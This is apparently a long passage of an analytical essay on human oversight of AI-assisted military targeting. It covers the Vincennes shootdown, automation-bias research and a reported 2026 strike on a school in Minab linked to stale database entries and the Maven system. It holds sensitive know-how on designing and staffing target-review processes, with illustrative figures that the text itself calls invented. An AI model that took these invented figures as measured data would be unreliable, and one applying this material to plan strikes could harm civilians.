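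The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, but just before the captain fired, his crew told him it was descending. Rear Admiral William Fogarty of US Central Command led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Navy analysts worked from the ship's data tapes, and witnesses on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had also seen the aircraft climbing.

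### How the crew came to report a descent

The senior officers of the Vincennes followed the battle on four large screens. The screens could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and identity, but not its current altitude. To find the altitude, someone had to select the aircraft on a console and read a number from a small text display. The officer then had to remember an earlier reading to know whether the aircraft was climbing.

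Captain Will Rogers did not usually read his own text display and relied on operators who were better trained to use it. His air-warfare officer had a text display directly in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it, later saying that he "had no reason to doubt them".

The main reports of a descent came from a petty officer who began calling out updates when the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Fogarty could not establish why he made them. He may have read out only the range, which was falling, and others took it for the altitude, or he may have confused the two himself. The numbers were easy to confuse because at 12 miles from the ship the aircraft was at 12,370 feet.

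By then the crew believed they were tracking an F-14 fighter, mainly because of a reply to the ship's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. About three minutes after the airliner took off, an operator saw a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Only military aircraft send Mode II codes. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but his query device kept listening at the original distance until someone adjusted it by hand, which nobody did for almost 90 seconds. The reply most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground.

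The ship's main system never attached that code to the airliner. For the whole flight it recorded only a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use but military aircraft can also send. An operator nevertheless tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens because of one brief signal.

The airliner's track number may have added to the confusion. The ship first listed the plane as track 4474, then as 4131. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) writes that Rogers asked about 4474 after the computer had given that number to a US Navy jet. The answer he got, "descending, speed 450 knots", was true of the jet.

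Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link between ships because no two aircraft had the same number at once, but someone could still have asked for the airliner by its old number. His timeline gives Cox some support. One operator briefly selected the old number, 4474, and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about that speed, when it was flying at about 380 knots.

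### Stress and expectation

Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. The crew had good reason to expect an attack, because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence had warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend. One of the ship's guns had also jammed, and the sharp turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks.

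The display also made the airliner's position look suspicious. A large screen showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The airliner was inside the corridor but more than three miles from its center, and Rogers took its distance from the line as a sign that it was not an airliner.

The Sides received the same F-14 report. Its captain saw the aircraft climbing, detected no radar signals from it, and judged that it was not a threat. His task was easier because his ship was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading toward him. Cox writes that he did not share his assessment because he assumed the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

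The senior officers who endorsed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles before any report of a descent reached him, but then held back because he detected no signals from a fighter's radar. A clear altitude display would have removed one reason to fire, but others would have remained, including that the aircraft was still heading toward him and had not answered repeated warnings.

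### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

The official record does not support Kahn and colleagues' example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It supplied the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and code, and people decided what it was. An operator first entered the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy".

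Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. So the crew overrode correct data, but Aegis never gave them a correct identification to reject. They needed to see what Aegis had measured, and telling them to trust its verdict would not have helped.

Their mistaken version also reached the public. Crowe at first announced that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. One crew member remembered 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

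### Showing trends, dates and evidence against the target

The shootdown led the Navy to study how officers make decisions under stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers made similar mistakes in simulators. They mixed up track numbers, misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later.

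The team designed a new display. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a graph showed where it had been. The display gave the age of each alert instead of the time it arrived. A panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming it carried a weapon.

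Eight expert teams each worked through two simulated missions with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they identified more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of the missions, but not in the last part. They also took more of the required defensive actions against imminent threats. The published results don't include how often teams engaged harmless aircraft, so the increase might partly reflect a greater readiness to act. The researchers did not test the panels separately, so the results can't show whether listing contrary evidence helped. Officers rated the contrary-evidence panel highly for avoiding mistaken engagements but looked at other parts of the display more often.

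For a target folder, the equivalent of the age display would be a date beside every fact. A single date for the whole folder can mislead, because the folder may combine yesterday's image with a ten-year-old database entry that lists the building as a barracks. Stale records were reportedly a factor in the Minab school strike. The folder should also show where each fact came from, so that reviewers don't count one source several times. On the Vincennes, three other people supported the report of a descent, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

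A panel of contrary evidence is harder to use, because most correct targets also have something odd about them. Suppose it shows a serious objection for 80% of wrong targets and 30% of correct ones. Among 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, the panel would show objections to 40 wrong targets and 285 correct ones. A reviewer who rejects every target with an objection would wrongly reject 30% of the correct ones. Investigating each objection for 15 minutes would take about 81 hours. If the software must always list an objection, reviewers may learn to skip the panel.

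### One recommendation or several

A single recommendation saves time but can stop reviewers from looking for alternatives. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of the pilots using it did so. Of the pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

The engineer Mary Cummings studied whether to show suggested solutions to operators of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile they can redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike, too many for an operator to compare by hand. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain had 64 engineering students choose missiles for new targets using printed mock-ups of a decision table. One version showed only the data, while the other also marked suggested solutions with icons.

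The version with suggestions did not necessarily improve performance, and the researchers saw signs of automation bias. They decided to automate little of the final choice. Software would rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead, and the operator would compare the rest. The operator might have information the software lacked, such as an intelligence report that another target would soon appear.

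The students chose weapons in a paper exercise, so the experiment can't show how often a target reviewer would catch a misidentified building. But the division of labor makes sense for target review too. Software is good at applying fixed rules, such as rejecting imagery older than a set limit, while people are more useful where the evidence is ambiguous.

A display can also show reviewers too much. Cummings and colleagues report that military users complained about both of two displays for assigning Tomahawk missiles. The detailed one was too much work, and the graphical one, which narrowed the options for them, had too little detail for them to understand the problem fully. In another Tomahawk experiment, operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets came quickly or slowly.

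Reducing the automation does not guarantee better checking. In an experiment with three aids that automated different amounts of a supervisory task, participants showed complacency and automation bias with all three.

A ranked list of ten buildings lets an officer choose among targets, but doesn't suggest that any of them is wrong. It would be more useful to show several explanations of one building, such as a missile store, a food warehouse or an empty shed, with the evidence for each. This would take longer to read, and if the software doesn't list "school", the reviewer may not think of it.

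### Advice before or after the reviewer's own judgment

The crew of the Vincennes heard "F-14" before most of the altitude readings came in. An analyst who has already read "missile store" may likewise be quicker to see missile carriers in a blurred picture of trucks. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's answer.

The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' survey kept their first answer more than 85% of the time, but they all answered before receiving advice, so we can't tell from the survey whether answering first helped. Benk and Miller found that seeing an AI's answer lowered people's standard of evidence. This gives some support for withholding the AI's answer at first, although their word puzzles were far simpler than a target folder.

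A first judgment also leaves a useful record. If an analyst writes "warehouse, no military activity" and then approves the building as a missile store, a supervisor can ask what changed. Without that record, the supervisor can't easily tell whether the software changed the analyst's mind.

But hiding the label doesn't fully hide the recommendation. If the queue contains only buildings the software nominated, the reviewer can guess the label, so the queue would also have to include ordinary buildings. Adding one for every ten nominated targets would increase the work by a tenth.

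A simpler option is a prompt that makes the reviewer think before approving. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the view that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. A reminder is probably not enough, since displaying the word "Verify" made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulation. A better prompt might be a question about the evidence, such as "What is the newest image that shows military use?" Reviewers may start copying the answer from the software's summary, so the question has to be one they can answer only by looking at the image itself.

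### Confidence scores

A confidence score is well calibrated if recommendations scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Well-calibrated scores would show reviewers where to concentrate their checks, as knowing that the software is weak on buildings did in the earlier example.

Showing a confidence score helps the reviewer only if the score covers the kind of error that matters. A vision model may correctly identify a walled compound with several buildings and give it a score of 98%, but that score doesn't measure whether the compound is still a barracks. Displayed beside the word "barracks", it could make an old record look newly confirmed. It would be safer to show separate scores for what the image contains and what the site is used for, or to state plainly that nobody has checked the site's use.

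Reviewers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reviewer starts with no opinion, looks at an image and puts the odds that it shows a missile store at 4 to 1, or 80%. The software, using the same image, also gives a score of 80%. Two independent findings of that strength would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both readings depend on the same misleading feature of the image, the right figure is still 80%.

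### Why explanations can raise agreement without improving judgment

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if the explanations for wrong recommendations look different from those for correct ones. The software might label a building a missile store and list a fence, large doors and frequent trucks as the reasons. A flour warehouse may have all of these too. If the reviewer finds such reasons convincing whether or not the software is right, they will accept more correct recommendations and more wrong ones.

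In the signal-detection model, the explanation has moved the reviewer's threshold without improving their sensitivity. The earlier reviewer catches 60% of errors and vetoes 10% of correct targets. If persuasive explanations cut the false-veto rate to 5% and sensitivity stays the same, the catch rate falls to about 46%.

| 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong | Without explanations | With explanations |
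|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 875 | 930 |
| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 27 |
| Correct targets vetoed | 95 | 48 |
| Correct decisions overall | 885 | 925 |

With explanations, reviewers agree with the recommendations more often, and they make more correct decisions because most recommendations are right. The explanations would look better in a test that counted only correct decisions, even though reviewers approve seven more wrong targets. If half the recommendations were wrong, the same increase in agreement would lower overall accuracy.

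Explanations also take time to read. In the earlier formula for time and sensitivity, with its invented values, a reviewer with 14.4 minutes per target catches 56% of errors. Spending four of those minutes on an explanation that adds no evidence would cut that to 44%. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

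Explanations are more useful when they direct the reviewer to something they can check. For example, "This identification depends on a database entry from 2014" is more useful than "The site has features consistent with military storage" because it shows the reviewer where the case might be weak.

Language models make this problem harder because they can write a fluent justification for almost any conclusion. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. For example, an intelligence report might say that a single unconfirmed source believes a building may hold missiles. If a summary shortens this to "the building holds missiles", nothing in the sentence shows the reviewer that the original claim was uncertain.

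Summaries also leave out evidence. Suppose a folder contains 40 pieces of evidence, one of which shows that the target is a school. A summary that kept eight at random would include that piece 20% of the time. A summary written to justify the strike might be even less likely to include it. Linking every sentence to its source would help reviewers check what the summary contains, but they would still have to open the folder to find what it omits.

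*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as using the AI's known strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly.

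The participants also wanted to know more about the AI's abilities and how it reached its decisions. The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, and a display that reviewers like could still lead them to approve more mistakes. Testing for this would require comparing catch rates and false-veto rates with and without the summary.

### The effort of approving and rejecting

Suppose a reviewer can approve a target with one click but has to write a ten-minute justification to reject it. When the queue is long, the easiest way to deal with a doubtful target is to approve it. In the threshold formula, the extra work counts against a veto, so the reviewer will want stronger evidence before rejecting a target. Designers may see this as a detail of the form. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision support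 systems raise issues that people do not always recognize as ethical.

One solution is to require reviewers to write the same short entry whether they approve or reject a recommendation, naming the fact that decided it. At one minute each, 1,000 entries would take about 17 hours. Under the lopsided rule, the earlier reviewer's 125 rejections would take about 21 hours, so requiring equal effort need not take more time overall. But this is a prediction from the threshold model rather than an experimental result, and reviewers may start pasting in stock phrases.

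Approving a planned strike should arguably take more work than rejecting it, because a wrong rejection usually only causes a delay.

The effort of checking matters too. On the Vincennes, accepting a shouted report took no effort, but checking it meant looking away from the large screen and reading a column of numbers. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and wanted the Navy to look for a way to make the query device follow the selected aircraft automatically.

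### What the remedies cost

Changes like those cost money to design but take little of the reviewer's time once installed. The same is true of putting a date beside each fact and adding an arrow to show a trend. Remedies that require the reviewer to think more take much longer. The table gives rough totals of reviewer time for 1,000 targets, based on invented times.

| Remedy | Assumption | Extra work |
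|---|---|---|
| Own judgment before seeing the software's answer | 5 minutes for every target | 83 hours |
| Second look when reviewer and software disagree | 30 minutes for each of 125 targets | 63 hours |
| Investigating contrary evidence | 15 minutes for each of 325 targets | 81 hours |
| Short written reason for every decision | 1 minute for every target | 17 hours |

Together these take about 244 hours, although some of the work would overlap. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock provide 240 hours a day, so a force that handled 1,000 targets a day would have to roughly double its reviewers or halve the number of targets. If it did neither, reviewers would have to hurry, which could cancel the benefit of the added steps.

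The second look is meant to reduce false vetoes. Suppose the first reviewer rejects 30 wrong targets and 95 correct ones, and a colleague then reinstates 76 of the correct targets but also 3 of the wrong ones. False vetoes fall from 95 to 19, but the number of wrong targets caught also falls, from 30 to 27. Whether the reduction in false vetoes is worth 63 hours and three more wrong targets depends on what the force would lose by delaying the 76 correct ones.

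A force could reserve the slow steps for cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as buildings in towns. If these made up a fifth of the list and raised disagreements and objections at the same rate as the rest, the extra work would fall to about 49 hours. But if the force selects them using the same database that mislabeled the school, the school may end up in the fast queue.

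## Reviewers who share the machine's data: the Minab school strike

Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The main US target database listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, so a reviewer could have carefully compared the target with its record and found no mismatch.

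Reported death tolls differ. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, 182 people in all, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) puts the toll at more than 150, including 120 children.

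An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and the government has never formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

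### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of an IRGC compound. Brumfiel (2026) and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) use satellite images to date the wall between the school and the compound. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays the details of the 2018 image from a Bloomberg investigation.

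| Date | At the site | In the target database |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound | Military site |
| 2016 | A wall divides them, and the school has its own entrance | Military site |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings are visible | Military site |
| 2019 | A US analyst notices the changes | Military site |
| 2026 | The school is in use | Military site |

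The analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Kaine (2026) complains that the military kept revalidating the school as a target despite the analyst's concerns.

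The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entries, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs MIDB, had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy, which the Minab compound served.

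Old imagery only partly explains the error. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. By then the pitch and the playground markings had been visible for at least a year. If both reports are right, someone who studied even the old imagery without first reading the label "naval facility" could have caught the error. Perhaps nobody studied it, or the label influenced how people interpreted it.

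Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But vetting might have repeated the mistake. The DIA is one of the four agencies that normally vote on targets, and if its analysts had consulted their own database, they would have found the site listed as military. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would have been more likely to disagree, because it specializes in imagery.

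The last identification before a strike probably added little either. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates, and the crew launching it is usually on a ship or submarine far out of sight of the target. The crew can confirm that the coordinates match the target folder, but they can't see features of the site, such as a playground.

### What the Pentagon's inquiry reportedly found

EconoTimes reported on October 23, 2026, that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. The officer in charge, who came from outside Central Command, submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress cited by Cohen. Central Command has held it since. A US official told CNN that the delay reflected failures going back years that needed more examination. Trump said in July that he did not think a conclusive report was possible.

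Most of what is known about its findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg for a September 2026 investigation. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes them as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, too little time and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan gives more detail, but the figures that follow are secondhand and come from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration.

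On the first day, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, Maven cut the work of building and checking target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. This resembles the errors of omission in the flight simulations.

Hegseth had also ordered cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. The Pentagon cut their number by about 90%, to fewer than 20 across the department, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

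The database entry had been wrong for years, so the cuts did not cause the original mistake, but they removed people whose job was to look for civilians and who might have used other sources. The school had a website and years of activity online, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. If it takes 15 minutes to look up a site on public maps, search for it online and examine a recent image, checking 1,000 targets takes 250 hours. That is a little over three working days for a team of ten, or about 31 for one person.

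It is unclear whether the old team would have made those checks. Public accounts don't show how many planned targets in Iran it normally reviewed, and the school stayed on the list while the team still had ten members.

### The warnings about old data

Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that information about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, which complicates the claim that nothing flagged the stale intelligence. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's summary. Two of the sources said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

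Both accounts can be true. One system may have flagged the age of many records while Maven did not flag the school specifically. But CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are unnamed, and the public can't compare their accounts with the report itself.

Warnings that a target's data is old are easy to dismiss, like frequent false alarms, when most of them concern correct targets. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carry such a warning and 25 of those 400 are wrong. Then 15 in 16 warnings concern a correct target. But at 15 minutes per target, ten reviewers could look at recent images of all 400 in ten hours.

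The force could also strike the other 600 first. Some targets on the first day could not wait, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whom the opening attacks killed. A building that had been in the database for more than a decade could have waited ten hours, unless commanders believed something valuable was about to leave it. No public account gives such a reason for Minab.

### Human error, speed or AI

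Officials and former officials have mostly blamed people. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

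Critics put more of the blame on the pace and on the software that made it possible. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as they can, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Officials still cite the volume as a success. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Harper.

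Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted by Erfan, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a feature to Maven to look for such deficiencies. Erfan treats this as a sign that the company had left a gap, but it is weak evidence of fault, because a company can improve a product after an accident without having caused the accident. Palantir's answer does show a problem in how people divided the work, since some of the staff were counting on Maven to find stale intelligence and Palantir did not consider that to be the software's job.

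Speed can't be the whole explanation, because staff had let the same building through review for years when no war was under way. No public account shows that AI mistook the school for a base. The military had classified the site as a base before Project Maven existed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. Kaine refers to "preselected lists". The software may only have retrieved an existing entry and ranked it. The New York Times reported that Claude, the language model in Maven, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

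The wrong entry therefore looks like the main cause, and the rush explains why nobody corrected it in time. If the database had been accurate, the school would probably not have been on the list, however rushed the work was. Whether a slower pace alone would have saved the school depends on how reviewers would have used the extra time. Rereading the folder would have achieved little, but looking at a new image, searching for the school's name or following up the warnings about old data could have saved it.

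The law of war requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to do so. The school's website makes it hard to argue that checking was impossible, although a staff with 1,000 targets might say that it was not feasible to check them all in time. That defense is weaker when the same command chose the pace and the Pentagon had cut the staff.

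### What shared errors do to the catch rate

A shared error is a mistake that reviewer and machine both make because both depend on the same faulty data. The earlier example had 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer who caught 60% of the errors. Suppose 30 of those 50 errors come from bad records that the reviewer also relies on, and the reviewer catches none of them. The reviewer still catches 60% of the other 20, which is 12, so the overall catch rate is 12 out of 50, or 24%.

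In general, if s is the share of errors that are shared, C the catch rate for the other errors and S the catch rate for shared ones, then

overall catch rate = (1 − s) × C + s × S

If the reviewer also vetoes 10% of the 950 correct targets, 893 targets pass and 38 of them are wrong, an error rate of 4.3%. The rate is 5% with no review and 2.3% in the original example. The reviewer has rejected 107 targets and may look thorough.

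The table compares ways to improve this review. The second row uses the catch rate that the earlier time formula gives for an hour per target. The third assumes that a second, equally good reviewer judges the same records independently.

| Change | Other errors caught (of 20) | Shared errors caught (of 30) | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 38 |
| An hour for each target | 15 | 0 | 35 |
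| A second reviewer | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| Perfect judgment, same records | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Correcting half the bad records beforehand | 12 | 15 corrected | 23 |
| A new source that exposes 60% of shared errors | 12 | 18 | 20 |

Even a perfect reviewer approves 30 wrong targets if all the evidence supports them. Correcting half of the bad records helps more than perfecting reviewers' judgment, and so does adding a new source, even a fairly unreliable one. An armed force that spends its whole budget on training and extra reviewers could therefore see little improvement.

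A catch rate of zero for shared errors is the worst case. Reviewers sometimes know a place from other work, or notice that a record is ten years old. If they caught 20% of the 30 shared errors, the overall rate would rise to 36%. The share of 30 in 50 is also invented, and there appears to be no public estimate of the true figure. The Los Angeles Times reported that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, which suggests that the Minab record was not the only stale one. Many errors of this kind may never become known, because mistakenly destroying an empty building attracts little attention.

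### Does a second AI check add independence?

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more open-source information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

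Running more software on the same record adds little independent scrutiny. If the entry reads "naval facility" and the second program relies on that entry, it will produce the same result as the first. The matching results can do harm by making people more confident, as happened with the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18.

A second check can help without new information if it compares evidence that nobody had looked at together. In the Minab case, the military already had an analyst's note about the changes, and images that probably showed a playground. A program with access to the database, the note and the images could have reported that they conflicted. The target database had no connection to the tool that held the note. The program would have needed one, and buying a different model wouldn't have supplied it.

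Open sources are more independent because the people who run a school's website don't copy its description from a US database. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. If such a check exposed half of the 30 shared errors in the example and reviewers acted on every correct flag, the overall catch rate would rise from 24% to 54%. If the check also wrongly flagged 5% of the correct targets, reviewers would have about 48 false flags to resolve, which would take 12 hours at 15 minutes each.

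Relying on public information has two serious weaknesses. Many civilian sites have no website or map entry, especially in poor areas or where the government restricts the internet, so finding nothing online is not evidence that a building is military. An enemy could also label a missile store as a school on a public map. A public listing should therefore prompt a fresh look at the site but not automatically remove the target, and the lack of a listing should not clear the target for a strike.

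The new checks may also make reviewers less careful. Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before it had that feature, and now that it does, they have more reason to treat the absence of a flag as clearance. If reviewers then caught only 40% of the other 20 errors, the total caught in the example would be 8 plus 15, or 23. This is still nearly twice the original 12, so the feature would be worth having. But the benefit depends on how many bad records it exposes, and the Pentagon has published no figures on that.

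Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. When it detects that a barracks has become a school, a person has to update the entry, or the next planner may see a barracks again. An analyst had already correctly identified the Minab site in 2019. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures exist for analysts to report such concerns and for the military to then review the target.

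## Authority to refuse, and the case for control before the strike

The analyst who noticed the changes at the Minab school in 2019 had the evidence to recognize the error, but the building stayed on the target list. A reviewer who spots a mistake can prevent a strike only if they have the authority to stop or delay it, they are protected from punishment for doing so, and someone acts on their objection.

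### What a refusal needs

Many of the reviewers in the American procedure can only advise, and the commander can attack a target even after the intelligence agencies vote against it. Commanders have a good claim to the final decision because they are responsible for the whole operation. But a force could let any reviewer delay a planned strike by taking the target off the list until a named officer answers the objection in writing. Delaying a strike on a warehouse would usually do little harm to the operation.

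The software also has to let operators refuse a recommendation. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), by an artillery officer in the Texas National Guard, argues that if operators can't change or override a system's fire commands, the system is effectively making the decision, even when a person formally authorizes it.

Reviewers also need to know what justifies a refusal. An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike and doesn't know whether to apply Australia's standard or a partner's. The strike goes well, but the essay attributes this to luck because the commander had to invent the procedure on the spot.

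Someone then has to act on the objection. A former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told a Sky documentary that analysts routinely warned senior staff about records that had gone years without review (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*). The agency's rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years. He said its leaders considered the existing upkeep acceptable. This is one man's account, but it fits what happened to the 2019 note about the school.

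Suppose reviewers notice 60% of wrong targets and report 70% of those, and commanders act on half of the reports. The review then stops only 21% of the wrong strikes. Better displays and more time would mainly raise the share of wrong targets that reviewers notice.

### Quotas, rank and commanders' expectations

There appear to be no public statistics on how often reviewers refuse targets or what happens to those who do. The evidence consists of testimony and individual cases. *The ‘Need’ for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) quotes an Israeli source who said that staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The source was describing target production, but reviewers under the same commanders could easily feel the same pressure.

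In the signal-detection model, an approval quota can let more wrong targets through even if the reviewer's skill doesn't change. The reviewer in the earlier example rejects 125 of 1,000 targets and catches 30 of the 50 wrong ones. If the commander demands 950 approvals, the reviewer can reject only 50. Rejecting the 50 most doubtful would catch about 19 wrong targets, so about 31 would get through instead of 20.

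Blame can have a larger effect. A commander sees every veto, because a target disappears from the list, but many wrong strikes never come to light. Suppose a reviewer would suffer nine times as much from blame for a wrong strike as from blame for a lost target. A reviewer who cared only about their career would still catch about 60% of errors if both always came to light, but only about 11% if one wrong strike in ten did. Few people care only about their careers, but a promise not to punish vetoes will do more good if the force also looks for the errors that reviewers miss.

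Senior leaders can also signal that objections are unwelcome. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks". During the war with Iran, he also ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps. Nobody has shown that his remarks or the review made lawyers object less often, but a lawyer considering delaying approval of a target has reason to take them into account.

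People do sometimes refuse orders. In 2003, for example, Patriot officers refused to fire on a second F/A-18. But people can also stay silent because they defer to better equipment. The captain of the Sides apparently did so when he kept his doubts about the supposed F-14 to himself.

An army loses less by refusing a strike when it has many other targets. Another Israeli officer whom Bo and Dorsey quote said that when an attack was called off, staff moved on to the next target, with 36,000 more waiting. If so, the army could have rejected the most doubtful names with little loss.

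### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict requires some checking of targets, whatever a commander prefers. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security notes that lawyers widely regard the rule as customary law. The Pentagon's manual gives examples of such precautions, including testing the reliability of information, checking the no-strike list, and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals.

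"Feasible" means practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets this to mean that the law requires a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Longer reviews have a military disadvantage because the same staff process fewer targets.

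On this reading, the duty depends on how often the software is wrong. Halving the errors in 1,000 recommendations would remove 100 wrong targets if 20% were wrong, but only 5 if 1% were. Wolf therefore lists measuring the error rate first among the possible precautions. A force that has never measured it can't be very confident that further checks would not be worthwhile.

In the earlier example of time pressure, ten reviewers with 14.4 minutes per target let about 22 of 50 wrong targets through. An hour per target would reduce that to about 12, but it would require 32 more reviewers on duty or delay 760 of the day's 1,000 strikes. If those 760 targets are buildings that will still be there next week, it is hard to call the longer review infeasible.

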